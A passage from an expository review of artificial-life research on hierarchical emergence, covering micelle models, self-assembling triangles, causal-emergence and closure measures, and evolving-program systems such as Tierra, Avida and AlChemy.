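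The particles obey rules that Mayer and Rasmussen derived from Newton's laws. Every force travels from site to site on the grid as "information particles". *Is It the Right Ansatz?* (Gross and McMullin, 2002) lists seven kinds of data that each monomer carries in the 2001 version: a colour used in scheduling, its type, the excluded-volume particles that stop monomers overlapping, incoming forces, its velocity, the positions of its bonding partners, and incoming binding forces. At every step the program spreads the information particles, makes new bonds, works out which way each monomer should go, moves it, and clears the grid for the next step.

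The runs started with monomers scattered at random, about half of them hydrophilic (water-loving) and half hydrophobic (water-avoiding). Monomers joined into chains with one hydrophilic head and a hydrophobic tail, and the chains then collected into micelles. A micelle has an inside and an outside, which a chain does not, so Rasmussen and colleagues counted this as a property emergent at order 3. They reported that whether the model could produce such structures depended heavily on how detailed the particles were.

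### Micelles from simpler particles

Gross and McMullin tested that last claim by writing a much simpler model. Their monomers store only a type and a list of bonding partners, and have no velocities or forces. At each step a particle tries, with fixed probabilities, to form a bond and to move to a random neighbouring site. It takes the move back if it breaks one of three rules:

- A monomer may not leave the neighbourhood of a monomer it has bonded with.
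- A hydrophilic monomer may not move if it would then touch less water.
- A hydrophobic monomer may not move if it would then touch more water.

Under the third rule, a hydrophobic monomer cannot move to a site where it touches more water particles than before. One that touches four, for example, may move to a site where it touches three or four, but not five. Its own moves can therefore take it further into a cluster of hydrophobic monomers but not back out into the water. The restrictions apply only to the particle that is moving, so a hydrophobic monomer may settle next to a hydrophilic one even if this leaves the hydrophilic one touching less water.

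Gross and McMullin placed 1,500 monomers of each kind at random on a lattice of 150 by 150 sites. Neighbouring free monomers bonded with a probability of 0.999 per step, and a chain gained a further hydrophobic monomer with a probability of 0.001. After 292 steps hardly any free monomers were left. Short, mobile chains then gathered around longer ones that barely moved, much as in the original model, and clear micelles had formed by a few thousand steps.

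If micelles are structures of order 3, then parts about as simple as any in the literature can form one. That would support the dogma that Rasmussen and colleagues had attacked.

### Do micelles have order 3?

Gross and McMullin then questioned the "if". They saw two ways to read "a structure of order *N*". On the looser reading, it is anything that contains a structure of order *N* − 1, so micelles qualify because they contain chains. A pile of sand also qualifies, because one can group neighbouring grains into pairs, then group those into pairs of pairs, and so on for as many orders as the pile's size allows. Baas's definition allows this if "no action" counts as a way for structures to interact.

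On the stricter reading, structures of order *N* − 1 must interact, either while the larger structure forms or afterwards. Gross and McMullin argued that micelles fail this test. Rasmussen and colleagues had described their micelles as stable, and Gross and McMullin took this to mean that the micelles are static once formed and need no further interaction between chains. The only remaining question was whether chains must interact to form a micelle.

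In a second run, the probability that two free monomers bond was lowered to 0.0995, so only about one meeting in ten produced a bond. Free hydrophobic monomers now clustered long before most of them had partners. At step 11,339 there were still very few chains outside the clusters. Hydrophilic monomers slowly attached to the outermost members of each cluster, and the chains then grew inwards. After more than 50,000 steps the lattice again had clear micelles, with an inside and an outside like the earlier ones. These micelles formed essentially entirely through interactions of single monomers, so by the stricter reading they have order 2.

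Stray chains might have time to drift in and do the actual building over 50,000 steps, so Gross and McMullin ran a control in which they switched bonding off until the clusters had formed, then switched it on at the original high rate.

| Run | Chance that two free monomers bond | Chance that a chain grows | What formed first | Time to clear micelles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.999 | 0.001 | Chains | A few thousand steps |
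| Second | 0.0995 | 0.005 | Clusters of single monomers | More than 50,000 steps |
| Third | 0, then 0.999 | 0, then 0.001 | Clusters of single monomers | Under 3,000 steps after bonding began |

One micelle followed in the third run gained a single hydrophobic monomer in 2,920 steps. Every chain contains at least one such monomer, so arriving chains can have added almost nothing to that micelle.

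The experiment shows that micelles can form without interacting chains in this model. Gross and McMullin admit that it doesn't show this for the original model, because their simplifications may have removed some interaction between chains that mattered there. They also note that if micelles have order 3, simple parts are enough to reach it. If micelles have order 2, their simple model is no evidence against the ansatz, but Rasmussen and colleagues no longer have their example of a third level.

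The stricter reading also has a drawback. It makes a structure's order depend on every way it could have formed, and someone may always find a shorter route. A living cell would still pass, because its organelles have to keep interacting to keep it alive, however it formed. Mayer and Rasmussen's 1998 micelles come closer to this than the motionless ones, since they help new chain molecules form and so reproduce. Gross and McMullin answer that reproduction isn't part of what makes something a micelle. That is true, but a micelle that reproduces might then have a better claim to order 3 than one that doesn't.

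### The defence

Rasmussen and colleagues replied that the simpler model was no evidence against the ansatz, because it belonged to a different simulation framework and was in any case no less complex than theirs. They also maintained that their own micelles had order 3, and explained why they valued realism.

The argument about frameworks has some merit, because changing only the order of updates can change how complex a simulation's parts must be. Rasmussen and Barrett describe a chain on a flat grid whose links all move at the same instant. No link may break away or land on another, so each needs information about all the others, and the links must become more complex as the chain gets longer. If the program instead moves alternate links, first one half and then the other, much simpler links can form chains of any length.

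The same example makes the ansatz hard to test. Nobody in the exchange gave a rule for deciding when two simulations share a framework, though Gross and McMullin asked for one. Without one, a defender can dismiss any successful simpler model by saying it belongs to a different framework.

The argument about complexity is also reasonable, because counting stored variables leaves out the rules. Gross and McMullin's monomers store very little, but their rules check each monomer's surroundings before and after a trial move and can undo the move. Rasmussen's monomers get information about their surroundings from the force particles that reach them, and those particles have to be stored. Comparing seven variables with two therefore partly measures where each program keeps its information.

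Realism matters for understanding actual soap. Nilsson and Rasmussen (2003) presented a more realistic model in *Cellular Automata for Simulating Molecular Self-Assembly*, using a three-dimensional lattice that represents water, heads and tails explicitly and in which collisions conserve momentum and kinetic energy. Realism has less bearing on how many levels a program can reach, since the parts of an artificial world need not resemble anything real.

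### An endless hierarchy of triangles

In *Self-Assembling Dynamical Hierarchies*, Dorin and McCormack (2002) took the ansatz literally and built a system that keeps the same parts throughout and sets no limit on the number of levels. The parts are equal triangles on a triangular grid. At each step, every triangle may move at random to a free neighbouring place. Triangles that touch then bond with probability *b*, and existing bonds break with probability *d*. A bonded group moves as one rigid body in the direction chosen for its upper leftmost member, and stays put if the move would cause an overlap.

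A triangle bonded on one edge comes loose as soon as that bond breaks, while one bonded on all three edges comes loose only when all three bonds are open at once. Broad, compact groups therefore tend to last longer than thin ones. Four triangles can form a larger triangle, four of those can form a still larger one, and so on until the simulation runs out of triangles or the computer runs out of memory.

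Dorin and McCormack compared the lengths of two descriptions to show that this nesting is more than an arbitrary way of grouping the pieces. Suppose *p* bits are enough to give the position and orientation of one piece. A structure of order *n* contains 4ⁿ⁻¹ small triangles, so listing them all takes 4ⁿ⁻¹*p* bits. The nested description specifies how four small triangles make a triangle of order 2, how four of those make one of order 3, and so on. Each of the *n* − 1 stages takes 4*p* bits, for a total of 4*p*(*n* − 1).

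| Order of the structure | Small triangles | Listing every triangle | Nested description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4*p* | 4*p* |
| 3 | 16 | 16*p* | 8*p* |
| 5 | 256 | 256*p* | 16*p* |
| 10 | 262,144 | 262,144*p* | 36*p* |

A nested description saves no bits at order 2, half of them at order 3, and nearly all of them at order 10. Sand fails this test unless its grains lie in a regular pattern, because naming pairs of scattered grains doesn't shorten the description. But a tiled floor passes because its pattern repeats, so a short nested description doesn't show that the nested pieces do anything together.

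Baas's definition also requires a new property at each order, and Dorin and McCormack meet this requirement with a deliberately silly example. A single triangle can move as a body of one, a group of four as a body of four, and a group of 16 as a body of 16. No smaller piece can move as a body of 16, so that property is emergent at order 3. The sequence can continue forever without the triangles becoming more complex.

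Read literally, this refutes the ansatz. Dorin and McCormack blamed the definition instead, because they doubted that Rasmussen and colleagues had such a trivial model in mind. They asked for a definition that would let researchers measure a property and determine whether it is emergent. In the accompanying talk, they suggested that their structures are emergent if a glider is, and said the model didn't excite them because it isn't interesting.

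Baas's definition doesn't capture a difference between the glider and the bonded triangles. An observer can use a glider's heading and speed to predict where it will be and what it will hit, but knowing that 16 triangles move as one body adds nothing to knowing that they have bonded. The hierarchy also may not form in a given run, because the rules don't favour nested triangles over other compact shapes, and Dorin and McCormack left the appearance of particular structures to chance.

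In *An Inductive Formalization of Self Reproduction in Dynamical Hierarchies*, Mishra (2018) tries to exclude trivial cases of one set producing another by requiring more causal paths between the two sets than there are members in the second. Suppose that three unrelated reactions turn *a* into *a′*, *b* into *b′* and *e* into *f*. An observer could say that the set {*a*, *b*, *e*} has produced the set {*a′*, *b′*, *f*}, but there are only three paths to three members, so the example fails. The rule is intended to ensure that at least one product depends on several members of the first set. Counting paths doesn't quite guarantee this, because two paths may start from the same member, but the rule is still meant to pick out parts that work together, which neither the sandpile nor the rigid triangles have.

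### Bonds that nobody programmed

The micelle models and the triangles all have programmed bonds. When two particles join, the program records each as the other's partner, and the designer's rules set when that record is made, when it is removed and how it limits movement. Groß and McMullin think this is one reason why such chemistries produce so little. A molecule in these models is its parts plus a few restrictions on movement that the designer chose in advance. Real proteins contain only a few kinds of atom, yet they behave very differently from one another because of how those atoms are arranged.

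Groß and McMullin imagined a chemistry in which bonds would follow from simpler rules instead of being programmed in. It has one kind of particle on a square lattice. Each particle attracts others in the eight squares around it and repels them at distances of two and three squares, and the fields of several particles add up. A particle moving fast enough to cross another's repelling zone falls into its attracting zone and stays there, so the two are bonded.

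In an example with invented numbers, a particle's field is −2 in the eight squares next to it, +2 at distance two, +1 at distance three and 0 beyond that, and lower numbers are more attractive. The eight squares around a lone particle are equally attractive. Two particles side by side have ten squares around them. Four of these, two above the pair and two below it, touch both particles and have a field of −4. The other six, three at each end, touch one particle and lie two squares from the other, so their field is 0. A third particle will therefore settle against the long side of the pair, a preference that no single particle produces and that the designer didn't specify.

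The model would need more work before anyone could run it. Groß and McMullin want particles to move roughly like billiard balls, without losing energy, but then a particle with enough energy to get in also has enough to get out. Something, such as a collision with a third particle, would have to remove the surplus. Groß and McMullin present the model only as an illustration and say that in this minimal form it would certainly not keep producing novelty. Several kinds of particle with different fields might do better.

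Cariani would still call the results combinatoric. Gliders also hold together without programmed bonds, but Groß and McMullin hoped for a world where such wholes combine into larger wholes with their own preferences.

### Later models

Lenaerts and colleagues describe a later system by Mikhail Prokopenko and others, a network of sensing and communicating cells for the body of an aerospace vehicle. Single cells link into chains, which form the second level, and a chain and the cells it encloses form the third. The enclosure has an inside and an outside, like a micelle. It is unclear whether the enclosure passes Gross and McMullin's stricter test, because a single chain can surround single cells without meeting another chain.

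Görnerup and Crutchfield, in *Hierarchical Self-Organization in the Finitary Process Soup*, built a model whose larger structures are organisations with no shape. Its parts are small machines with a finite number of states, and each reads a string of 0s and 1s and writes another. When two machines meet, the program feeds the output of one into the other and treats the combination as a new machine, which replaces a randomly chosen member of the population.

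Some sets of machines maintain themselves. For example, machine B reads an alternating string and swaps its 0s and 1s, and machine C reads the same string and leaves it unchanged. B combined with B swaps every digit twice, which leaves the string unchanged, so the result is C. B combined with C gives B, and C with C gives C, so combining them only ever produces B or C. Görnerup and Crutchfield call a connected set of this kind a meta-machine. Adding a machine A that copies any string makes a larger meta-machine, but only A combined with A yields another A, so A dies out and the set shrinks to B and C.

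In 15 runs with 500 machines and no supply from outside, meta-machines appeared without anyone designing them and then broke down in steps. One with four members gave way to one with two, and finally a single type of machine that copies itself took over. Görnerup and Crutchfield also studied populations that received random two-state machines from outside. The variety of reactions was greatest when these made up about one replacement in ten. At that rate, its maximum rose steadily, by about one bit for every 1,300 replications, while the individual machines stayed fairly simple. When most replacements came from outside, the individual machines were more complex but the network of reactions was less varied.

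The model therefore has machines, self-maintaining sets of machines, and larger sets that contain smaller ones. Self-maintenance is a new property of the sets, since a set can maintain itself when none of its members can do so alone. The larger sets are less clearly a new level, because the smaller sets also maintain themselves. The growth depended on the random machines from outside, and without them the population always lost the organisation it had built.

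## Is a new level in the system or in the observer's description?

Rasmussen's group disagreed with Gross and McMullin about whether a micelle has order 2 or order 3 because they read Baas's definition differently. They could have agreed on the position of every simulated particle and still disagreed about the order. Disputes like this suggest that levels may belong to descriptions of a system and not to the system itself. Researchers' answers range from a test based on the observer's surprise to formulas that need only the system's states and rules.

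### Surprise as a test

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, thought that their colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely. A programmer looks for the bug when a bank's accounting program does something strange, but the designers of a society of simulated creatures may report its strange behaviour as emergent. Ronald and colleagues had no formal definition of emergence, so they proposed a test inspired by Turing's idea of judging a machine's intelligence by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation.

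A system passes if it meets three conditions. Its designer has described the local interactions between its parts in one language. An observer who fully understands the design describes the running system's overall behaviour in a different language. The connection between the local interactions and the overall behaviour is not obvious to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

Ronald and colleagues tried the test on four cases. Simulated wasps, each placing bricks according to a table of nearby arrangements, built nests much like real ones and passed. Langton's ant passed because of the road it builds. Simulated birds flock by following three rules: avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading and stay near them. Their flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but the technique has since become so common in computer graphics that it may no longer surprise anyone. The last case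 was a robot that follows walls because one of its behaviours seeks walls and another avoids obstacles. Its designer, Luc Steels, called this emergent because the robot never senses its distance from the wall as such. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, since anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work out the result.

The flocking program does the same thing now as it did in 1987, so we can't use a test that it can pass one year and fail another to decide whether flocks are a level in the program. Ronald and colleagues accept that the result depends on how sophisticated the observer is. Without the condition about surprise, their test is close to Steels's definition, under which a behaviour is emergent if describing it requires categories that aren't needed to describe the parts. That definition covers wall-following and gliders, but also the shape of a circle.

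### Changing the model or its framework

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, replace surprise with an explicit model. A biologist's model might list the species in a pond and how they interact. Behind it lies what Banzhaf and colleagues call a meta-model, the stock of concepts from which such models are built, much as the key of a map lists the symbols that the map may use. They then distinguish three kinds of novelty:

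- Variation fits the existing model. A finch's beak gets longer.
- Innovation changes the model but not the meta-model. A new species joins the ecosystem.
- Emergence changes the meta-model. Single cells form the first multicellular organism, and the biologist needs a concept for a new kind of whole.

Their own meta-model assigns level 0 to unstructured parts, and an entity of level *N* must contain at least one entity of level *N* − 1. Only the first entity at a new level counts as emergence, and later ones count as innovations.

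The scheme resembles Cariani's emergence relative to a model, but it sets a higher standard. Cariani's robot showed creative novelty when it became sensitive to sound, because the observer had to add an observable to the model. Banzhaf and colleagues count adding another variable of a familiar type as innovation, so a robot that already has on-off sensors would show emergence only if describing its new behaviour took more than another such variable.

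Cellular automata can nevertheless meet this standard, and Banzhaf and colleagues list large-scale coherent patterns in them as a possible example. They point out that a program has an engineering model, which specifies the code, and a scientific model, which describes what people observe when the code runs. Conway's rule contains no gliders, but an observer whose concepts cover only live and dead squares must extend those concepts to describe a moving glider. An observer who expects gliders from the start would record only variation or innovation in the same run.

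Banzhaf and colleagues don't assume that reality consists of discrete levels. An elephant and a bacterium it carries can be on the same level in a model of how the two interact, and on different levels in a model of what the elephant consists of. The type of novelty also depends on the model. When a species dies out, the change counts as variation if the modeller sets its population to zero, and as innovation if the modeller deletes the species from the model.

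Banzhaf and colleagues also explain why simulations reach so few levels. If every entity has ten parts, an entity of level 6 contains a million parts of level 0. Programmers therefore hard-code some structures that would otherwise have to form by themselves. The researchers call these shortcuts, and as far as they know every artificial-life simulator has used some. The programmed bonds in the micelle models look like one. A shortcut prevents emergence at the level it hard-codes but not at the levels above.

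### The case for real levels

In *Explaining Emergence: Towards an Ontology of Levels*, Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997) hold that levels exist whether or not anybody describes them. They reject both immaterial life forces and the view that only elementary particles exist. In their view, a whole is more than its parts because the parts stand in particular spatial relations, and these relations are as objective as the particles.

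In their account, levels are "inclusive". Living things are made of physical matter and can't change physical laws, but those laws alone don't give the principles by which a cell is organised. The four primary levels they suggest are the physical, biological, psychological and sociological, with many sublevels such as cells and populations. A level forms in two stages, first its entities and then the relations between them. On Earth, many kinds of primitive life may have competed before the cell with DNA won, and the biological level then grew out of relations between cells, such as those of ecology and heredity. Applied to Life, this suggests that a lone glider is only an entity, and that a level of gliders also requires collisions between them.

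Emmeche and colleagues require patterns that organise themselves and remain stable and reproducible, because otherwise ornaments would count. Gliders qualify because most random starting grids produce them, but the logic gates that people have assembled from guns do not. None of this requires indeterminism, and Emmeche and colleagues cite chaos theory to show that a fully deterministic system can be unpredictable.

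Emmeche and colleagues' main argument against reduction is that someone who knew only the positions and speeds of molecules could not identify the change from liquid to gas without already having the concept of a phase. The argument seems right, but it is about what a person needs in order to recognise something, so it supports a claim about knowledge better than a claim about what exists. They concede that any list of levels ultimately rests on epistemological grounds, and that scientists may one day reduce what they now call emergent, but deny that this makes levels mere ways of knowing.

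They are hopeful but cautious about computer simulations. Researchers can rerun an artificial universe under changed conditions to see when a phenomenon appears, and simulated networks in which molecules help to make one another point towards an explanation of how life began. But they still found the origin of the genetic code and its translation machinery a mystery, and they left open how far a computational model can explain emergence in the material world. Their view of form seems to cover gliders, since the squares keep their arrangement whether or not anyone looks at the screen.

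### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Tufts University, tries to settle the matter by measuring causes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The position of every molecule in the room would let someone predict the reading. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of molecules was not, because countless others would have produced the same result.

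Hoel's calculations use Markov chains, systems in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that nothing else in the system would have produced the effect. For a system with *n* states, two numbers generalise these ideas:

determinism = 1 − *H*(next state, given the present state) / log₂ *n*

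specificity = *H*(next state) / log₂ *n*

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible next states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over those states, which equals log₂ *k* for *k* equally likely states. The first entropy is the average uncertainty about the next state when the present state is known, and the second is the uncertainty when it isn't. Both give every present state equal weight. Determinism is 1 when every state has a single possible successor, and specificity is 0 when all states lead to the same one. The combined score, CP (for "causal primitives"), is determinism plus specificity minus 1.

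Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, and once in D it stays there. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, from A, B or C, and zero from D. If all four present states are equally likely, the average uncertainty is 1.189 bits, so determinism is 1 − 1.189/2 = 0.41. All four next states are then equally likely too, which makes specificity 1 and CP 0.41.

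Grouping A with B leaves three states. The combined state and C each lead to the combined state two times in three and to C one time in three. Less is left to chance, so CP rises to 0.58. Adding C to the group leaves only two states, each of which always leads to itself.

| Description | Determinism | Specificity | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| AB, C, D | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
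| ABC, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AD, BC | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The total gain, 0.59, is the system's degree of causal emergence. The last row shows that a badly chosen grouping weakens causes. The good grouping is not strong emergence, because anyone can work it out from the four states. Hoel claims that the description reduces to the lower scale but the gain in causal strength does not.

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi published the first version of the theory in 2013. Its measure, effective information, equals CP multiplied by log₂ *n*, and the theory selected the one scale where this was highest. In the example it rises from 0.81 bits to 0.92 and then to 1. But the factor log₂ *n* lowers the value for descriptions with few states, which can hide a gain in CP. If the system instead consists of two pairs of states and moves at random within whichever pair it is in, effective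 information is 1 bit for both the four states and the two pairs. The old measure therefore shows no emergence, although CP doubles from 0.5 to 1. Hoel makes the same point with two groups of four states.

The second version drops the size factor and counts what each scale adds along a path from fine to coarse. In the example, grouping A with B adds 0.17 and including C adds a further 0.42. Hoel also measures how evenly these gains are spread along the path, which he calls emergent complexity. Of two similar eight-state systems, the one without intermediate structure had 1.67 bits and the one with it had 2.07. Hoel (2026) presents this theory in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, published in *Patterns*.

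Someone has to choose the path, though Hoel suggests taking the longest one that leads to the highest score. *Emergence* (2025), a multidisciplinary review, similarly criticises the theory for needing a strategy for grouping states beforehand. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) remove the need to choose a path by scoring every possible grouping and crediting each with its gain over the highest-scoring finer grouping beneath it. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and in the example only four of the coarser groupings add anything: the three that pair two of A, B and C, and the one that combines all three.

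The search still starts from a chosen list of basic states and assumes that all the transition probabilities are known. Checking every grouping also quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Eight states have 4,140 groupings, and for networks of 40 states Jansma and Hoel had to sample paths instead. Even a three-by-three patch of Life has 512 states. So in practice, anyone using this method to find the levels of an artificial-life program has to decide where to look.

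### Levels as software

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from the fact that when a program adds two numbers, the answer depends on the numbers and not on what individual electrons are doing. They look for macrostates in other systems that are self-contained in the same way, and define three kinds of closure that relate the detailed history of a system, *X*, to the history of some macrostate, *Z*.

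Informational closure means that the past of *Z* predicts the future of *Z* as well as the past of *X* does. In symbols,

*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*),

where *I* is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Rosas and colleagues test for causal closure by comparing two imaginary machines. Each state of the first machine is a group of pasts of *Z* that give the same probabilities for the future of *Z*. Each state of the second is a group of pasts of *X* that give the same probabilities for the future of *Z*. If the states of the two machines match one to one, the past of *Z* contains every detail relevant to its future, and *Z* is causally closed.

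Computational closure also uses a machine for *X*, whose states group together pasts of *X* that give the same predictions about its future. If each state of this machine belongs to a single state of *Z*'s machine, *Z* carries out a simplified version of the whole system's computation.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. When *Z* depends only on the present microstate, either one implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

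One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of *n* molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. If *q* is 0.5 and 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, whichever 30 they are. The count is therefore closed, and a simulation can follow its 41 possible values instead of about a trillion microstates.

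A system can have several closed levels, one inside another. If a walker wanders over a network of tightly linked communities, a description that tracks only its current community can be closed, and so can one that tracks only the size of that community. Rosas and colleagues consider all coarse descriptions, keep the closed ones, and arrange them from fine to coarse. They then combine those that have the same machine. This avoids counting two copies of one process as two levels, and it identifies pure noise, which is closed but has a machine with only one state.

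In theory, no observer has to propose levels in advance, but Rosas and colleagues say that the machines of large systems are difficult to estimate in practice. Their definition also admits things that hardly look like levels. Under Rule 150, a cell in a ring turns black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. Each black cell affects three cells, so whether the total number of black cells is odd or even never changes. On a ring of four, for example, one black cell becomes three, then one again. This parity is closed and stores one bit, so it counts as a software-like process, although it doesn't pick out any structure made of cells.

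By Hoel's measure, however, no grouping of that ring's states produces a gain, because each of the 16 states has exactly one successor and one predecessor and CP is therefore already 1. Hoel objects that closure shows only that a coarse description is an accurate summary, not that it adds anything to the system's causal workings. The two approaches also disagree about the four-state example. The grouping into ABC and D is closed, but because A, B and C all have the same future, the machine for the four original states also has just two states. By Rosas and colleagues' standard, the grouping performs the same computation as the full system, whereas Hoel's measure gives it a gain of 0.59.

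### Whether a run can add a level

A program that takes no input and uses no real randomness has a determinism of 1 in its full description, but it can still show causal emergence. Suppose A and B both lead to A, and C and D both lead to D. Specificity is 0.5, so CP is 0.5, and grouping A with B and C with D raises CP to 1. A gain is also possible in Life, because many of its grids share a successor. If no two states share a successor, as on the ring of four, the gain is always zero. When a program uses pseudo-random numbers, the result depends on the description. If the description leaves out the generator's state, the program looks noisy, and grouping may then raise its score.

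Every gain comes from the table of transition probabilities, which is complete before the program starts. Jansma and Hoel even choose tables so that exactly one of a system's 877 groupings contributes. In that case, the designer has clearly supplied the level.

The score depends on what the program would do from states that a particular run may never enter, so what happens in that run does not affect it. A run on a finite grid ends in a cycle, in which every microstate has one predecessor and one successor. If we scored only those microstates, CP would be 1 and there would be no emergence. Hoel thinks the score should include states outside the run, because causation concerns what would happen if somebody intervened, not only what does happen.

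Closure has the same limitation. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has causally closed levels if and only if the states of its machine can be grouped in a way that depends on the transition probabilities alone. They assume that the system's statistics stay the same over time, and leave other cases to future work. A run in which a new kind of structure appears partway through violates this assumption.

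Neither measure would detect the arrival of a computer built from gliders. If the starting grid contains only the intact machine, the contents of its memory are closed, so someone can predict them without following the squares. A stray glider that hits the machine can break this closure. Across all possible starting grids, the memory isn't closed, and most grids have no memory at all. If such a machine ever assembled itself from a random start, the table of transitions would be the same before and after, and so would any score calculated from it. Cariani could therefore accept both measures without changing his argument. To detect the machine's arrival, a researcher would have to measure how the run changes over time, as people who study evolving programs try to do.

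## What have populations of evolving programs produced?

People who build evolving programs leave more to chance than the builders of micelles and triangles did. They start with programs that can copy themselves or one another, add a source of copying errors, limit memory so that not every copy can survive, and watch which programs spread.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray modelled Tierra on the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared in a comparatively empty world, rather than on the origin of life (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He wrote the first self-copying program by hand and hoped that evolution would diversify it. He thought most evolutionary simulations were dead ends because the researcher lists the possible genes and decides what counts as fitness, so evolution can never go beyond the list.

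Tierra's programs, which Ray called creatures, live in a "soup" of 60,000 bytes of memory. Each byte holds one instruction, so the soup has room for 750 copies of the 80-instruction ancestor. Every creature has its own simulated processor, and Tierra runs the processors in turn, each for a short time. To reproduce, a creature requests a free block of memory and copies its instructions into it. The copy then becomes a creature with its own processor. A routine called the reaper kills creatures to free memory. Random errors occasionally change an instruction.

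Ordinary machine code would hardly evolve under these conditions, because almost any random change breaks it. Part of the trouble is that its instructions contain numbers, which greatly increase how many different instructions are possible. In *Core Wars*, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory, some versions of the language have only ten operations, but Ray counted about 10¹¹ different instructions once the numbers were included. Tierra has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. A creature that needs the number 5 starts from 0, flips the last binary digit to get 1, shifts left twice to get 4, and flips the last digit again.

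Ray also changed how programs jump. An ordinary jump gives an exact address, which becomes wrong as soon as the code moves. In Tierra, a short pattern such as 0001 follows the jump instruction. The processor searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues from there. A creature can write only in memory that Tierra has allotted to it, but it can run code anywhere, so a jump may land in a neighbour's code.

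One of the first parasites in Ray's Tierra had 45 instructions and lacked the ancestor's copying code. When it tried to jump to the missing code, the system's search found the matching pattern in a nearby host, and the parasite used the host's code to copy itself. Some hosts then evolved immunity. Hyperparasites also exploited the parasites. A parasite that ran a hyperparasite's code lost control of its processor and ended up copying the hyperparasite. Later forms could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved that slipped in between the members and diverted the copying to themselves. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had had no idea Tierra would produce all these types. The smallest creature had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

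Some groups of programs in Tierra can reproduce although none of their members can do so alone, which makes these groups the nearest thing in Tierra to a new level of organisation. Parasitism is a new relation between programs, but a parasite and its host don't form a larger unit that acts as one.

### Longer programs that were no more complex

Ray described these results as open-ended evolution. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish checked whether Tierra's creatures grew more complex. He ran Tierra for six billion instructions and gave each creature processor time in proportion to its length, so long programs were at no disadvantage. He then set the creatures against one another in pairs and treated any two that behaved identically as the same type, which left 26 types.

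Standish's measure of complexity depends on how many programs behave in the same way. If a program has 80 instructions and 20 of them could be anything without affecting its behaviour, its complexity is 60 instructions. Calculating the measure took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors. A simpler method, which counts the positions where at least one possible mutation changes the behaviour, takes about three hours. Standish's measure was never more than 58% higher than this count.

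Five of the 26 types show the trend.

| First appeared after (millions of instructions) | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70 |
| 359 | 236 | 64 |
| 2,461 | 194 | 43 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26 |

The longest creatures reached 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor that Ray wrote by hand. All nine types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions had complexity scores between 26 and 44. One reason may be that a creature that uses its neighbours' code needs less of its own. An ecosystem could therefore become more intricate while its members became simpler, and measuring creatures one at a time could miss this. In Standish's later, longer runs, which compared sources of randomness, one creature reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity, but the growth did not continue.

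Ray next tried to use the outside world as a source of complexity. His team ran a version of Tierra across the Internet, with creatures that used several processors at once, like the cells of a body. According to Standish, the creatures kept this multicellular form as they mutated, but they did not become more complex.

### Avida's rewards

Avida also starts with a handwritten self-copying program, but it gives extra processor time to creatures that perform any of a series of arithmetical tasks specified by its designers. Without these tasks, reproduction rate is the only trait that distinguishes one creature from another. Standish reports that complexity rose over time when the tasks were included.

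This suggests that Tierra's creatures had too little to adapt to, but it doesn't show open-ended evolution, because people wrote the list of tasks. The programs that perform the tasks can still be new to the designers, who specified what to compute but not how. Once a population can do everything on the list, though, the rewards don't drive further evolution. Standish lists Avida and Tierra among systems that produced a rich variety at first and then petered out.

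### Functions that react with one another

Walter Fontana and Leo Buss asked where self-copying things come from. Evolutionary theory starts with genes, individuals and populations without explaining them, a gap they called the "existence problem" in *The Arrival of the Fittest* (1994). They made a similar complaint about differential equations, which no one can write down without first listing the entities involved.

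AlChemy is an artificial chemistry whose molecules are mathematical functions written in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take other functions as inputs. For example, λx.x is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The function λx.λy.x takes an input x and returns a new function, which ignores its own input and returns x. When λx.λy.x collides with the identity function and acts on it, the result is a third molecule, λy.λx.x, which differs from the first two and returns the identity function whatever its input.

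An AlChemy run starts with about a thousand random functions. At each step the program picks two, applies the first to the second, simplifies the result as far as possible and adds it to the population. It then removes a random function to keep the total constant. Some expressions can never be fully simplified, and because of the halting problem no general method can identify them all. The program therefore stops simplifying after a fixed number of steps and discards any unfinished result.

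Fontana and Buss found three levels.

- **Level 0.** Functions that copy, such as the identity function, take over the population.
- **Level 1.** If the program forbids reactions that simply copy an input, a set of functions may survive in which members produce one another, although none copies itself.
- **Level 2.** Two Level 1 organisations exist together, joined by "glue", functions that arise when members of one organisation react with members of the other.

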